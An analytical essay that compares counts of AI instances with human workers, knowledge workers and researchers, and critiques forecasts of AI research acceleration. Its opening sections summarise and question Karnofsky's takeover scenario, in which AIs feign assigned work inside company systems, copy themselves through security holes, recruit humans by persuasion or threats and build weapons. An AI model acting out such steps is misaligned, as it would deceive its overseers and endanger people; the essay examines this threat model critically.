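Karnofsky stipulates the third premise. He asks only whether an attack could succeed and leaves why AIs would attack to other essays, so an argument that AIs will be friendly doesn't answer his. He compares disembodied AIs to a large, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about both for the same reason.

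The conclusion doesn't follow from those premises alone. AIs equivalent to hundreds of millions of clever, united desk workers could still lose to someone who switches off their servers. The conclusion also depends on the AIs turning desk work into physical resources before people stop them.

Karnofsky tries to fill this gap in an appendix. The AIs could recruit human allies by persuasion, threats or honest offers, and the allies could rent property and servers in their own names. The AIs could also break into a company's systems and appear to be doing their assigned work. Once they had a safe site, they could earn money, build factories and develop weapons there, until no government could attack the site without unacceptable losses. Karnofsky admits this is speculative. Each step seems possible, but the scenario is weak because many steps must succeed without anybody reacting in time.

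Critics of the essay doubt that anyone could use so many new workers. A manager who gained a thousand staff overnight would have to write job descriptions, set up teams and decide who reports to whom before getting much work from them. Absorbing new workers is easier when everyone does the same thing, as in a mine. Office work has to happen in the right order, and people who don't know what their colleagues are doing will duplicate or undo each other's work.

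The same critics concede that scientific research may split into independent pieces more easily than most office work, that firms can practise on weaker systems first, and that AIs could supervise other AIs. The work of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is some evidence that they were right. But 317 million is about 30,000 times as many agents, and the 10,000 were all working on one problem.

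Karnofsky can reply that his argument doesn't depend on the copies finding jobs in their first year. He expects people to spread AIs through the economy gradually because it is profitable, until the AIs are helping to run companies and perhaps operating vehicles and military drones. In this scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, as a population may do before a revolution. Difficulty managing them would delay this process without preventing it, but it is a reason not to expect hundreds of millions of productive workers as soon as training ends.

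Another objection is that the copies would help mainly in sectors suited to knowledge work. A new drug needs laboratory tests, clinical trials, a regulator's approval, a factory and a sales force. Ten million more chemists would not shorten a two-year trial to one year. After a year, a company with an enormous AI workforce might own many valuable designs but have very little to sell, although it could probably borrow against the designs.

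Karnofsky would answer that the AIs don't have to be useful everywhere, because they can buy what they lack with the money they earn where they are useful. He suggests that a large population of AIs with well-paid skills, such as trading, could have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

This works up to a point, since an AI-run firm could at first pay people to build things, as software companies do now. But money can only buy what the physical economy can make, and if hundreds of millions of traders look for the same mispriced shares, most will find nothing. To out-produce humanity, the AIs would need control of a large share of the world's factories, mines and power stations, and we can infer very little from the number of copies about how long that would take.

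Some critics accept that an AI takeover is plausible but don't think the numbers are enough to support that conclusion. They expect rivalry between states to matter more. If the United States and China each see the other's AI as a mortal threat, governments may pay for the first human-level systems and house them in hardened sites with their own power supply. The AIs would then have a protected base without tricking anybody. A country behind in the race would also be tempted to skip safety work.

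Karnofsky largely concedes the point about numbers. In a second scenario in his appendix, people are cautious and run only a few human-level AIs. One of them finds enough security holes to copy itself onto other servers, recruits a few people and starts earning money to rent more servers. He borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman for this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The danger comes from the spare hardware that could run copies, even if hardly any are running yet.

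In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky described the risk as an AI "population explosion", which also emphasizes growth. A starting ratio of 4% or 9% is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs could take over. Small forces have also defeated large populations, so AIs might not need to outnumber us.

The essay's premise about AIs acting together deserves more attention than it gets. On how they would coordinate, Karnofsky says little more than that AIs could open email accounts and write to one another. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may be good at predicting each other and may find cooperation easy, but humans are also very similar to one another and often fail to cooperate. The argument depends on how many instances would join an attack, because any that stayed loyal would add to the human side. If 317 million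 copies split evenly, AI would give the attackers no advantage in numbers.

### Farmers and nurses

The 3.6 billion employed people include farmers and nurses, whom a software instance can't replace without machines. It can tell a farmer when to spread fertiliser, and Chrimes and colleagues mention small models that do this on a mobile phone and others that identify crop diseases. But a person still has to spread the fertiliser, and only about a quarter of people in low-income countries were online in 2022.

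The nurse's case is a little different, because part of the job is desk work. Suppose a nurse spends a fifth of each shift on records. One instance that works nonstop at human speed supplies the hours of 4.38 workers, so it could do the records of about 20 nurses and free the hours of four. A thousand more instances on the same ward would free no more of the nurses' time, because there would be no more records to write. Dividing the number of instances by the number of nurses does not show this limit.

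Jobs like these are a large part of world employment. In lower-income countries a large share of workers are in agriculture, many of them on their own or a family's land. About 58% of the world's workers were in informal employment in 2025, meaning work without contracts or protections, and in Sub-Saharan Africa the share was nearly nine in ten. Our World in Data's examples of informal workers are street vendors, domestic cleaners, casual construction workers, small-scale farmers and people who make crafts at home. Nearly all of these examples involve lifting, carrying, cooking, cleaning or making something. But informality depends on a job's legal status, not on whether the work is physical, so the 58% isn't an estimate of the jobs that software can't do.

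When a claim says AI could replace some percentage of the world's workers, the denominator should be the number of people whose work can be done from a computer, not all 3.6 billion workers.

Farmers and nurses belong in the denominator when the question is about humanity's total capacity. In Karnofsky's imagined conflict, farmers feed the human side and nurses keep it alive, while an electrician who can cut the power to a data centre may be worth more than many programmers. Leaving these people out because software can't do their jobs would ignore an advantage the humans have and make the AIs look stronger than they are. Farmers also belong in comparisons based on world output, which includes the harvest.

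If the human total includes people who dig, drive and build, the AI total should include the robots, vehicles and factories that AIs control. Karnofsky compares resources as well as numbers.

Official workforce figures also leave out a lot of human capacity. A daughter who feeds and washes her elderly father without pay is outside the labour force, although a nurse who does the same work is employed. The 6.2 billion people aged 15 and over are a better comparison than the 3.6 billion with jobs if the question is about everything people can do, although they include many who are too ill or too old to do much.

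### A country of geniuses

AI can also be compared with the population of a country. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, every one of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. The country stands for the AI systems that he thinks companies may build within a few years. He asks readers to decide how worried they would be as the national security adviser of a major state.

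Fifty million is 0.6% of the world's population, about as many people as live in South Korea. Karnofsky's comparison is alarming because the copies approach humanity in number. Amodei's country is small, but it is alarming because its people are brilliant, fast and apparently on the same side. Readers can also imagine a country having a leader, a plan and an army, and declaring war, but they are unlikely to think of "9% of the global workforce" that way.

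Comparing the AIs to a country also makes them seem fewer than they are, because real countries have children and pensioners. Worldwide, about 44% of people have jobs. At that rate, a country of 50 million people would have 22 million workers, and supplying 50 million workers would take about 115 million people, slightly fewer than live in Japan. In Amodei's country everybody works, and nobody has to raise or teach the next generation. It can grow as fast as its owners can buy chips, without waiting fifteen years for children to reach working age.

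Speed makes a bigger difference, and the essay gives several figures for it. In Amodei's definition of powerful AI, millions of instances work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the passage about the country, he writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, then settles on ten cognitive actions for every human one.

At ten times human speed, 50 million AI geniuses would do as much thinking as 500 million people. If that multiple compares them with people only during working hours, their work on nights and weekends is extra, and they would supply the hours of 2.2 billion full-time employees, more than half of all the paid work in the world. If the multiple already includes nights and weekends, the figure stays at 500 million, or about an eighth of the world's paid work. Neither figure accounts for the quality of the AIs' thinking. The figures also don't apply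 to work that depends on physical processes, such as a harvest or a clinical trial, and Amodei notes in his definition that the response time of the physical world may limit the AIs.

On the other hand, the word "country" suggests an independence that the AIs would lack, because they would have no territory. A real country has land, farms, ports and a border it can defend. The AIs would run in data centres on other countries' soil and use their electricity, and their hosts could in principle turn them off. They would first have to win their independence, by the sort of steps in Karnofsky's appendix.

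Amodei thinks the best counterargument to the claim that such a country could take over the world is that the AIs lack bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robot development or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that controlling events requires a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Employees and soldiers do this, but usually because an institution pays them or can punish them, so the AIs would need to capture or build such an institution.

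The image of a country makes it easy to assume without noticing that the AIs act as one, which is the third premise of Karnofsky's argument. Some of the dangers Amodei lists don't depend on this assumption. When he considers terrorists using AI, he calls the AIs "a country of mercenaries", some of whom work for the terrorists while the others presumably work for somebody else. When he considers mass unemployment, the country takes part peacefully in the world economy. His definition allows the copies to work together or to act independently on unrelated tasks, as instances serving different customers do today.

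He also rejects the theory that training will inevitably produce AIs that seek power. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and their developers can't yet reliably predict or control the result. He calls the analogy imperfect because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to alien in their motives. The key question for him is whether they would choose to take over, and the answer doesn't depend on whether there are 50 million of them or 5 million.

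## Comparison with knowledge workers

An AI without a body can't harvest crops or turn a patient in bed, so many forecasters leave out farmers and nurses and compare AI instances with *knowledge workers*, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. Li and Bye, for example, write that AI agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined. They put the number of these workers at 100 million, so their most capable agents, running nonstop, would work 1.4 to 7 times as many hours.

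Knowledge workers are an attractive comparison class because they do the same kind of work as AI models. An accountant and an AI model both take in documents and figures and produce more of them, so a ratio of agents to accountants compares two groups that do accounting. However, there is no agreed definition of a knowledge worker. Depending on the definition, the United States has between 60 million and 100 million of them, and the world has between 600 million and 1.25 billion.

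### Machlup's messengers and Drucker's engineers

The economist Fritz Machlup made the first large attempt to measure the knowledge sector, in *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962). He found that education, research, the media, information services and the machines that handle information made up about 29% of US national product in 1958. He defined knowledge-producing workers very broadly, from scientists who create something new to messengers who deliver a letter unchanged.

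The management writer Peter Drucker usually gets credit for the term "knowledge worker", which dates to his books of around 1959. He meant people who apply ideas and theory to their work rather than muscle or manual skill, and who mostly learned to do so through formal education. This definition includes an engineer but not Machlup's messenger.

The term never became an official category. People don't use it of themselves either. KMWorld's *Knowledge worker*, a trade magazine article, points out that a factory worker in a pub would happily introduce himself as one, but hardly anybody would say "I'm a knowledge worker". A survey can't simply ask people whether they belong, so anyone who wants a number has to decide where to draw the line. (Researchers, a small subset, are easier, because governments count them directly.)

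### Drawing the line by occupation

The ILO's International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) sorts all jobs into ten major groups. A common way to count knowledge workers is to add up the first three: managers, professionals, and technicians and associate professionals. They make up roughly a fifth of world employment, or about 700 million people. Adding the fourth group, clerical support workers, brings the total to around 900 million.

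This method uses data that many countries already collect, which is an advantage. But ISCO groups jobs by the type of work and the level of skill required, not by whether a computer could do them. The second group includes surgeons and nurses, and the third includes chefs, airline pilots and professional footballers. Yet leaving out the fourth group excludes data-entry clerks, whose work suits an AI instance better than almost any other job.

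### Drawing the line by home working

In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how many Americans could keep working during a lockdown, using a method that also fits AI well. Their paper, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, uses O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, partly from surveys of the people who do them. Dingel and Neiman ruled out any occupation if the answers showed at least one obstacle from a list, such as working outdoors every day, wearing protective equipment most of the time, operating vehicles as an important part of the job, or hardly ever using email. They then counted the people in the remaining occupations.

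"How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?" (2020) found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. With about 160 million Americans in work, that is around 60 million people. The share of jobs was above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom but below 25% in Mexico and Turkey. ILO economists estimated that year that about one job in six worldwide could be done from home, which would be 600 million people today.

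Someone who works from home reaches colleagues only through a screen, as an AI instance does. This makes home working the closest of the available definitions to the AI that Karnofsky stipulated, which can do anything a person can do remotely. However, the definition covers any job that people *could* do from home in an emergency, including some that lose a lot when done that way, such as most teaching jobs.

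### Where 100 million and 1 billion come from

Writers on AI mostly use neither method. They use round numbers, and the numbers have a weak basis.

Li and Bye's figure of 100 million comes from a forecast about AI agents by the consulting firm Deloitte, which gives "over 100 million knowledge workers in the US, and over 1.25 billion" worldwide. Deloitte cites a single reference for both numbers and doesn't explain who counts as a knowledge worker.

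Deloitte's worldwide figure of 1.25 billion "knowledge workers" probably comes from Forrester's *The Global Information Worker Population Swells To 1.25 Billion In 2018*, since the two numbers are identical. Forrester, a market research firm, was counting *information workers*, which it defined as people who use a smartphone, PC or tablet for work for about an hour or more a day. It notes that Uber drivers and cashiers now qualify. Its count was 478 million in 2012 and 865 million in 2016. The amount of analysis and writing in the world can't have grown 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2018, but the number of people using a phone at work may well have. If Deloitte did use Forrester's number, its "knowledge workers" include Uber drivers and cashiers.

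Another source for the figure of a billion is a press release about office software, in which Gartner (2019), a rival research firm, forecast 1.14 billion knowledge workers by 2023 without defining the term. Gartner (2021) later described knowledge workers as people in knowledge-intensive occupations "such as writers, accountants, or engineers". It expected 51% of the world's knowledge workers to be working remotely by the end of that year, and remote workers to make up 32% of all employees. If every remote worker were a knowledge worker, knowledge workers would be 32 ÷ 51, or 63%, of employees. The corresponding figures for 2019, 27% and 17%, also give 63%. The world has about 1.8 billion employees, excluding the self-employed and people working on a family farm, and 63% of that is 1.13 billion, close to the 2019 forecast. This could be a coincidence, but Gartner's class probably includes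 nearly two-thirds of all employees, many more than its examples suggest.

The figure of 100 million American knowledge workers is easier to reproduce. US labour statistics show about 70 million people in management, professional and related occupations and about 30 million in sales and office jobs. These add up to 100 million, but the total includes surgeons and supermarket cashiers.

| Definition | United States | World |
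|---|---|---|
| Jobs that people can do from home | 60 million | 600 million |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 70 million | 700 million |
| The same plus clerical workers (and, in the US, sales) | 100 million | 900 million |
| Gartner's forecast for 2023 | – | 1.14 billion |
| Deloitte | over 100 million | over 1.25 billion |

A billion is therefore the right order of magnitude for a broad class that includes many workers whose jobs are partly physical. It is too high, perhaps by two-thirds, for only those whose whole job an AI without a body could do. Counting 60 million Americans instead of 100 million raises Li and Bye's ratio from 1.4–7 to 2.3–12.

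### The arithmetic of *Compute as People*

*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, estimated that the existing chips could do about 1% of the world's knowledge work if AI were already good enough to do all of it. The essay is short and shows its calculations, so it is a good example of how a comparison with knowledge workers can go wrong.

The first step converts chip time into human labour. METR's tests of AI on software tasks suggested that $80 of model use, at the prices developers pay, bought about as much work as a human engineer does in 13 hours. That is roughly $6 per hour of human work, about half of Amazon's cloud price for an hour on an H100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip. So about half an hour of H100 time equals one hour of expert labour, on tasks that models can already do.

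The second step multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 amounted to about 4 million H100s, and caseymilkweed treats this as the world total.

4 million chips ÷ 0.5 chip-hours per human hour = 8 million human hours per hour

The essay then sets "8 million AI worker equivalents" beside 1 billion human knowledge workers, gets 0.8%, and rounds it to 1%.

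The error is in the change from "8 million human hours per hour" to "8 million workers". The chips supply 8 million hours of work in *every* hour, including three in the morning on a Sunday. The billion people are a headcount, and each of them works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Putting both sides in the same unit gives a different answer:

8 million × 8,760 = 70 billion hours a year

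70 billion ÷ 2,000 = 35 million full-time workers

35 million ÷ 1 billion = 3.5%

We can instead correct the human count for hours worked. Averaged over the whole year, about 228 million of the billion knowledge workers are working at any given moment, and 8 million is 3.5% of that. This correction divides the human count by the round-the-clock factor of 4.38, which changes the result more than any choice of definition in the table above. The figure would be 5.8% with 600 million people in the class and 2.8% with 1.25 billion.

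The essay's main conclusion still holds, because even at 3.5%, the chips of 2024 were far too few to replace the world's office workers. The true figure was lower, since AI companies need many of their chips for training and experiments. The error affects the forecast more. The essay assumes that the cost of running models keeps falling tenfold a year, which takes AI from 1% of the comparison class in 2025 to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. At that rate, AI would take 2.1 years to go from 0.8% to 100%, but only about a year and a half from 3.5%, so the error makes the predicted date for reaching 100% about eight months later.

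The essay's guess of tenfold a year was reasonable. It cites a fall in the price of a million tokens from a model of GPT-4's quality, from about $40 to $0.10 in under two years. The capacity of the world's chips to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. But cheaper tokens at GPT-4's quality only buy more workers of that quality, and people mostly want the newest model, which costs more to run. In Li and Bye's estimate, the same chips would supply the hours of eight billion full-time workers with a cheaper model, but only 14% to 70% of a billion with the most capable ones.

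The first step is less reliable than the unit error alone suggests. It divides the price of using a model by the price of renting a chip, and both prices include a profit margin. For example, if an H100 rented for $3 an hour, $6 would pay for two hours of chip time, and the 8 million figure would fall to 2 million. Accounting for the model developer's margin would raise the figure, because only part of the $6 is spent on chips.

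A 2026 blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, repeats the unit error less obviously. It defines a digital employee as an agent that works 40 hours a week, and estimates the number from revenue and from hardware, among other methods. The revenue method divides what customers pay by the price of 160 hours of output a month and gets about 8 million. The hardware method counts how many streams of text the world's chips can produce at once and gets 6.8 million, or 0.7% of a billion knowledge workers. The two estimates are close only because the hardware method counts each stream as one digital employee, although a stream runs 168 hours a week and could do the shifts of 4.2. In the post's own unit, the hardware supports about 28 million digital employees, roughly 3.5 times the revenue estimate.

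In the post, the billion knowledge workers also earn a total of $50 to $70 trillion a year, or $50,000 to $70,000 each. That is a normal office salary in a rich country but far above one in India or Nigeria. The total seems to come from multiplying a well-paid professional's salary by a worldwide count that includes clerks and drivers.

### Doctors, site engineers and teachers

Drucker himself noticed the problem of jobs that mix knowledge work with manual work. In a 1999 article on the productivity of knowledge workers, he gave the example of a brain surgeon, who may spend hours on a diagnosis that requires the most advanced knowledge and then performs an operation that is largely manual work. He called people who do both kinds of work *technologists* and thought they might be the largest group of knowledge workers.

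A count of whole jobs has to put each person who spends only part of the week on computer work entirely inside or outside the class. The alternative is to count hours, so that someone who spends 40% of the week on computer work adds 0.4 of a full-time equivalent.

Time-use studies give some idea of the shares. In a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 American doctors during office hours and found that they spent 49% of their time on electronic records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. In the OECD's 2018 survey, lower secondary teachers reported working about 38 hours a week and teaching for about 20 of them. Marking, planning and meetings took up much of the rest, and only part of that work happens at a computer. An engineer supervising a building site might spend 40% of the time on drawings, schedules and reports, but that figure is a guess.

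The table applies each method to 1,000 people in each job, assuming that computer work takes up half of the doctors' hours, 40% of the site engineers' and 30% of the teachers'. It also assumes that site engineers wear a helmet for most of the day, which is enough for the job to fail Dingel and Neiman's test.

| Job | By ISCO group | By home-working test | By hours of computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
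| Doctors | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Site engineers | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
| Teachers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The home-working test and a count by hours give similar totals but include different people. The home-working test counts a teacher's whole day, including playground duty, but none of a doctor's paperwork. Counting by hours would also include some work from outside the usual class, such as a nurse's record-keeping and a plumber's accounts.

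For claims about how much work AI could take on, hours are clearly the better unit, but counting them ignores how the parts of a job depend on each other. A doctor who examined a patient can write the notes quickly, while an AI instance that did not see the examination needs a recording or someone to tell it what happened. Doctors would therefore still spend some of the 500 full-time equivalents of desk work on dictating and checking.

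Whole jobs are the better unit for claims about replacing people, because a doctor who loses half of their work still has the other half to do. If five doctors in one clinic each lose half of their work, the clinic might in principle need only three of them. But five site engineers on five building sites can't be reduced to three, because every site needs somebody there.

### Can an instance do the job?

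The main objection to this comparison class is that even a job done entirely on a computer may be more than an AI instance can do. Knowledge workers have to find out what a client really wants, notice when last year's figures don't match, and remember agreements made months earlier. Standard tests of AI leave most of this out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests built from paid digital work other than coding. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession.

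In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tried to close that gap by testing models on its own work. The 11 tasks came from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each of the six models got about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch's staff could hand the task over.

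The leading scores of about 65% in October were well short of the employee standard. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but still made a chart too crowded to read easily. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Part of the 65% may therefore come from the easier criteria, with the harder part of the job still to do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, but they also fell short of the employee standard in the November retest.

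The tests are good evidence about one small research organisation, but they cover only eleven tasks, and the people who set the standard also hold the jobs. Allowing one attempt without help is also stricter than what a new employee faces, since a manager would normally comment on a first draft. One round of comments might fix some of the failures, such as the overcrowded chart, though making those comments is also work for the manager.

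The results are a bigger problem for the largest AI counts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks, and Li and Bye's 1.9 billion cheaper agents would run on such a model. Their smaller counts assume the most capable models, so they are a fairer match for knowledge workers.

### Counting only the work that AI does well

Defenders of these counts can reply that an instance doesn't have to do a whole job. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI (90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million) is the number of people it would take to match OpenAI's models on tasks the models can already do. Epoch says this doesn't mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million employees.

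Counting only tasks that AI does to an acceptable standard makes the AI count defensible, but the human count then needs the same restriction. Suppose a billion knowledge workers spend a tenth of their working hours (an illustrative figure) on such tasks. That work would occupy 100 million people full-time. Over a year, Epoch's digital workers come to about 10 million full-time equivalents, which is 1% of all knowledge workers but 10% of the full-time workers those tasks would occupy.

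The restriction also limits how many instances are useful. At the top of Li and Bye's range, agents would supply the hours of 700 million full-time workers, seven times the 100 million in the example. Beyond the first 100 million, they would have no suitable work unless people wanted more of it. Demand probably would grow, up to a point, because the work would be so cheap. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of a software engineer's debugging, which costs $50 to $100, for $1 to $10. A company that paid for ten charts a month might ask for a hundred, but it would still need people to read them, which would limit how many it could use.

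Checking AI work also takes human time. If a person needs 12 minutes to check work that would have taken a person an hour, the AI saves 48 minutes. An instance that works around the clock at human speed does the work of 4.38 full-time employees, and checking its work at that rate takes 0.88 of a full-time employee. Checking ten million full-time equivalents of AI work would take 2 million people. Checking time falls sharply when AI becomes reliable enough at a task that nobody has to look at every result, as it nearly has for basic charts at Epoch. The labour saved then rises even if the number of instances stays the same.

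## Comparison with scientists and engineers

Most knowledge workers keep existing organisations running, while a much smaller group develops new drugs, chips and AI models. People who expect AI to speed up technical progress therefore compare AI instances with scientists and engineers. The world has about 11 million researchers, so adding another 11 million would double its research labour, whereas adding 11 million workers to the world economy as a whole would raise employment by 0.3%.

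### What makes someone a researcher

Most governments count researchers by the rules in the OECD's *Frascati Manual*. The 2015 edition defines them as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Their work has to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible for others to reproduce or use. A chemist trying to develop a better battery material qualifies, but one who runs the same purity test on every batch doesn't. Doctoral students count as researchers. Technicians and support staff count only in the wider category of research and development (R&D) personnel.

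The OECD asks countries to count researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Statisticians divide a person's annual R&D hours by the annual hours of a full-time job, so a lecturer who spends 40% of the year on research counts as 0.4. No one can count as more than 1, so a scientist who works 70 hours a week counts the same as one who works 40. But the usual conversion counts an AI instance that runs nonstop as 4.38 FTEs, which makes the AI workforce look somewhat larger than it should.

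UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, put the world total at 8.85 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, 13.7% more than in 2014. If the number has kept growing at that pace, it is now about 11 million.

Some American figures are much larger because they include many people who are not researchers. The US National Science Foundation counted about 36 million people in the country's science, technology, engineering and mathematics workforce in 2021, or 24% of all American workers. It included jobs that require considerable technical knowledge, such as nursing and electrical work, and about half of the people it counted had no bachelor's degree. UNESCO counted only about 1.4 million researchers in the United States in 2018.

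The smallest group is the staff of the frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that these labs employ on the order of 10,000 people, not all of whom do research.

| Group | Size | Nonstop instances that would work the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| US technical workforce | 36 million people | 8.2 million |
| Researchers worldwide | 11 million FTEs | 2.5 million |
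| US researchers | 1.4 million FTEs | 320,000 |
| Frontier AI lab staff | about 10,000 people | 2,300 |

The last column assumes that every instance works at human speed and never waits. Lab staff are a suitable comparison for claims about how fast AI itself will improve, and the 11 million are the right group for claims about technology in general. The 36 million are of little use for either kind of claim, since most of them apply existing knowledge.

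### Forecasts of AI research labour

Between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of human researchers produce the current progress in AI. The LessWrong post that imagined a hundred million AGIs also argues that if a similar number of AI workers could do the same job, progress should speed up substantially, and the resulting better models would make better AI workers. At the post's low estimates of 40,000 to 100,000, the first AGIs would match or outnumber the people doing AI research, though they would add no more professionals to the economy than a mid-sized city has.

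AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research, came with a more detailed forecast. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected such a company to be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, with only 6% of its computing power. Dean puts human thought at 10 words a second. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. If they ran nonstop, they would do as many hours of thinking as about 220 million full-time researchers, 20 times as many as the world has.

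Dean's quarterly table gives a lower estimate than the summary. For the end of 2027, it lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, each copy works at 32 times human speed, and together they are equivalent to 85 million full-time researchers. Both estimates assume that an AI that produces words faster also finishes research faster, which is doubtful if it has to wait a week for an experiment.

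In the same table, the number of copies doubles over the course of 2027, from 300,000 to 600,000, and their speed nearly doubles, while AI progress goes from 4 times its normal pace to 2,000 times. Copies and speed together increase research labour less than fourfold, so almost all of the forecast acceleration comes from the assumption that the AIs become better researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the argument for research in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year, as developers install more chips and get more work out of each one. They conclude that AI could plausibly produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

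If AI labour grows 25-fold a year, the starting point hardly matters. If AI did the equivalent of 1% of the world's research this year, it would do a quarter as much as all human researchers next year and six times as much the year after. The weak step is treating AI labour as a substitute for research labour. A 25-fold increase in AI labour adds little to research if the models can't do the parts of the job that limit the pace of the rest.

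After these forecasts came out, staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

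These numbers are quite uncertain. When METR included models from all developers in its main measurement, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can fully check the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that this puts Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Dean's table first shows a fourfold speed-up in early 2027, so a twofold speed-up in autumn 2026 is at least consistent with it.

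### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's main internal platforms in August 2026. Dean forecast that a leading company would have ten times as many in early 2027.

Anthropic had a little over 3,500 employees, and between eight and nine agents for each of them. The agents outnumbered the combined staff of all the frontier labs by about three to one. They were equivalent to 0.3% of the world's researchers by number, or 1.2% if all the agents worked nonstop.

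The same number of agents can represent very different amounts of labour. If all 30,000 worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as 131,000 full-time employees, or 37 for each person on staff. If they spent 80% of their time waiting, as agents in Anthropic's interactive sessions did, they would work as many hours as 26,000 full-time employees. Interactive sessions alone can't explain the count of 30,000, because about 5,000 busy instances would be enough to produce the 6-to-1 ratio of agent hours to employee hours. The other 25,000 must have been running autonomously or waiting.

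Most of these agents probably aren't researchers in the Frascati sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. AI has become very good at this work. On a test of reproducing published results, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But a person who carries out experiments designed by someone else is usually a technician under the Frascati rules, and an agent that does the same should count as one too.

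Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. People were therefore still leading about three-quarters of the work, even though there were more than eight agents per employee. Describing Anthropic as having 30,000 extra researchers would be wrong, although the growth since February suggests that the description could become more accurate quite soon.

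### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a cleaner case, because all the agents had the same research task and the running time is known:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 ÷ 2,000 hours = 440 working years

The 88 hours already include the nights, so multiplying by the round-the-clock factor is unnecessary. The calculation leaves out serial speed. If each agent worked through an argument ten times as fast as a mathematician, the total would be 4,400 working years. The total would halve if the agents spent half their time waiting for one another.

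The 440 years of work is a lot for one problem but very little compared with the world's research. It would take a mathematician ten 44-year careers, while the 11 million researchers, all working at the same time, would put in the same 880,000 hours in about five minutes.

The 440 working years may not be more than people had already spent on the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution in 2000, and seventeen mathematicians working on it full-time since then would have reached that total by now. More than seventeen people have worked on the equations of fluid flow, though few of them full-time on this question.

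I would not infer from this that the agents were better mathematicians hour for hour.

The agents began with everything that people had published on the subject, and people disagree about how much their method owed to unpublished human work. They clearly shortened the wait for a solution, since no university could hire 10,000 mathematicians and have a solution three days later.

### Why 49 times the researchers may give 7 times the progress

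More researchers don't produce proportionally more progress. Growth economists, following Charles Jones, often express this with an equation such as

g = c × R^λ × A^−β

where g is the rate of technical progress, R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 49 multiplies the rate of progress by the square root of 49, which is 7. Each researcher then contributes a seventh as much as before.

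The exponent is below 1 mainly because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Two teams may try the same idea in the same month, when their combined work would have been more useful if one had finished before the other started. AI instances could duplicate more work than people do, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to think of the same ideas. They could also duplicate less, if they keep a shared record of everything they have tried and read it.

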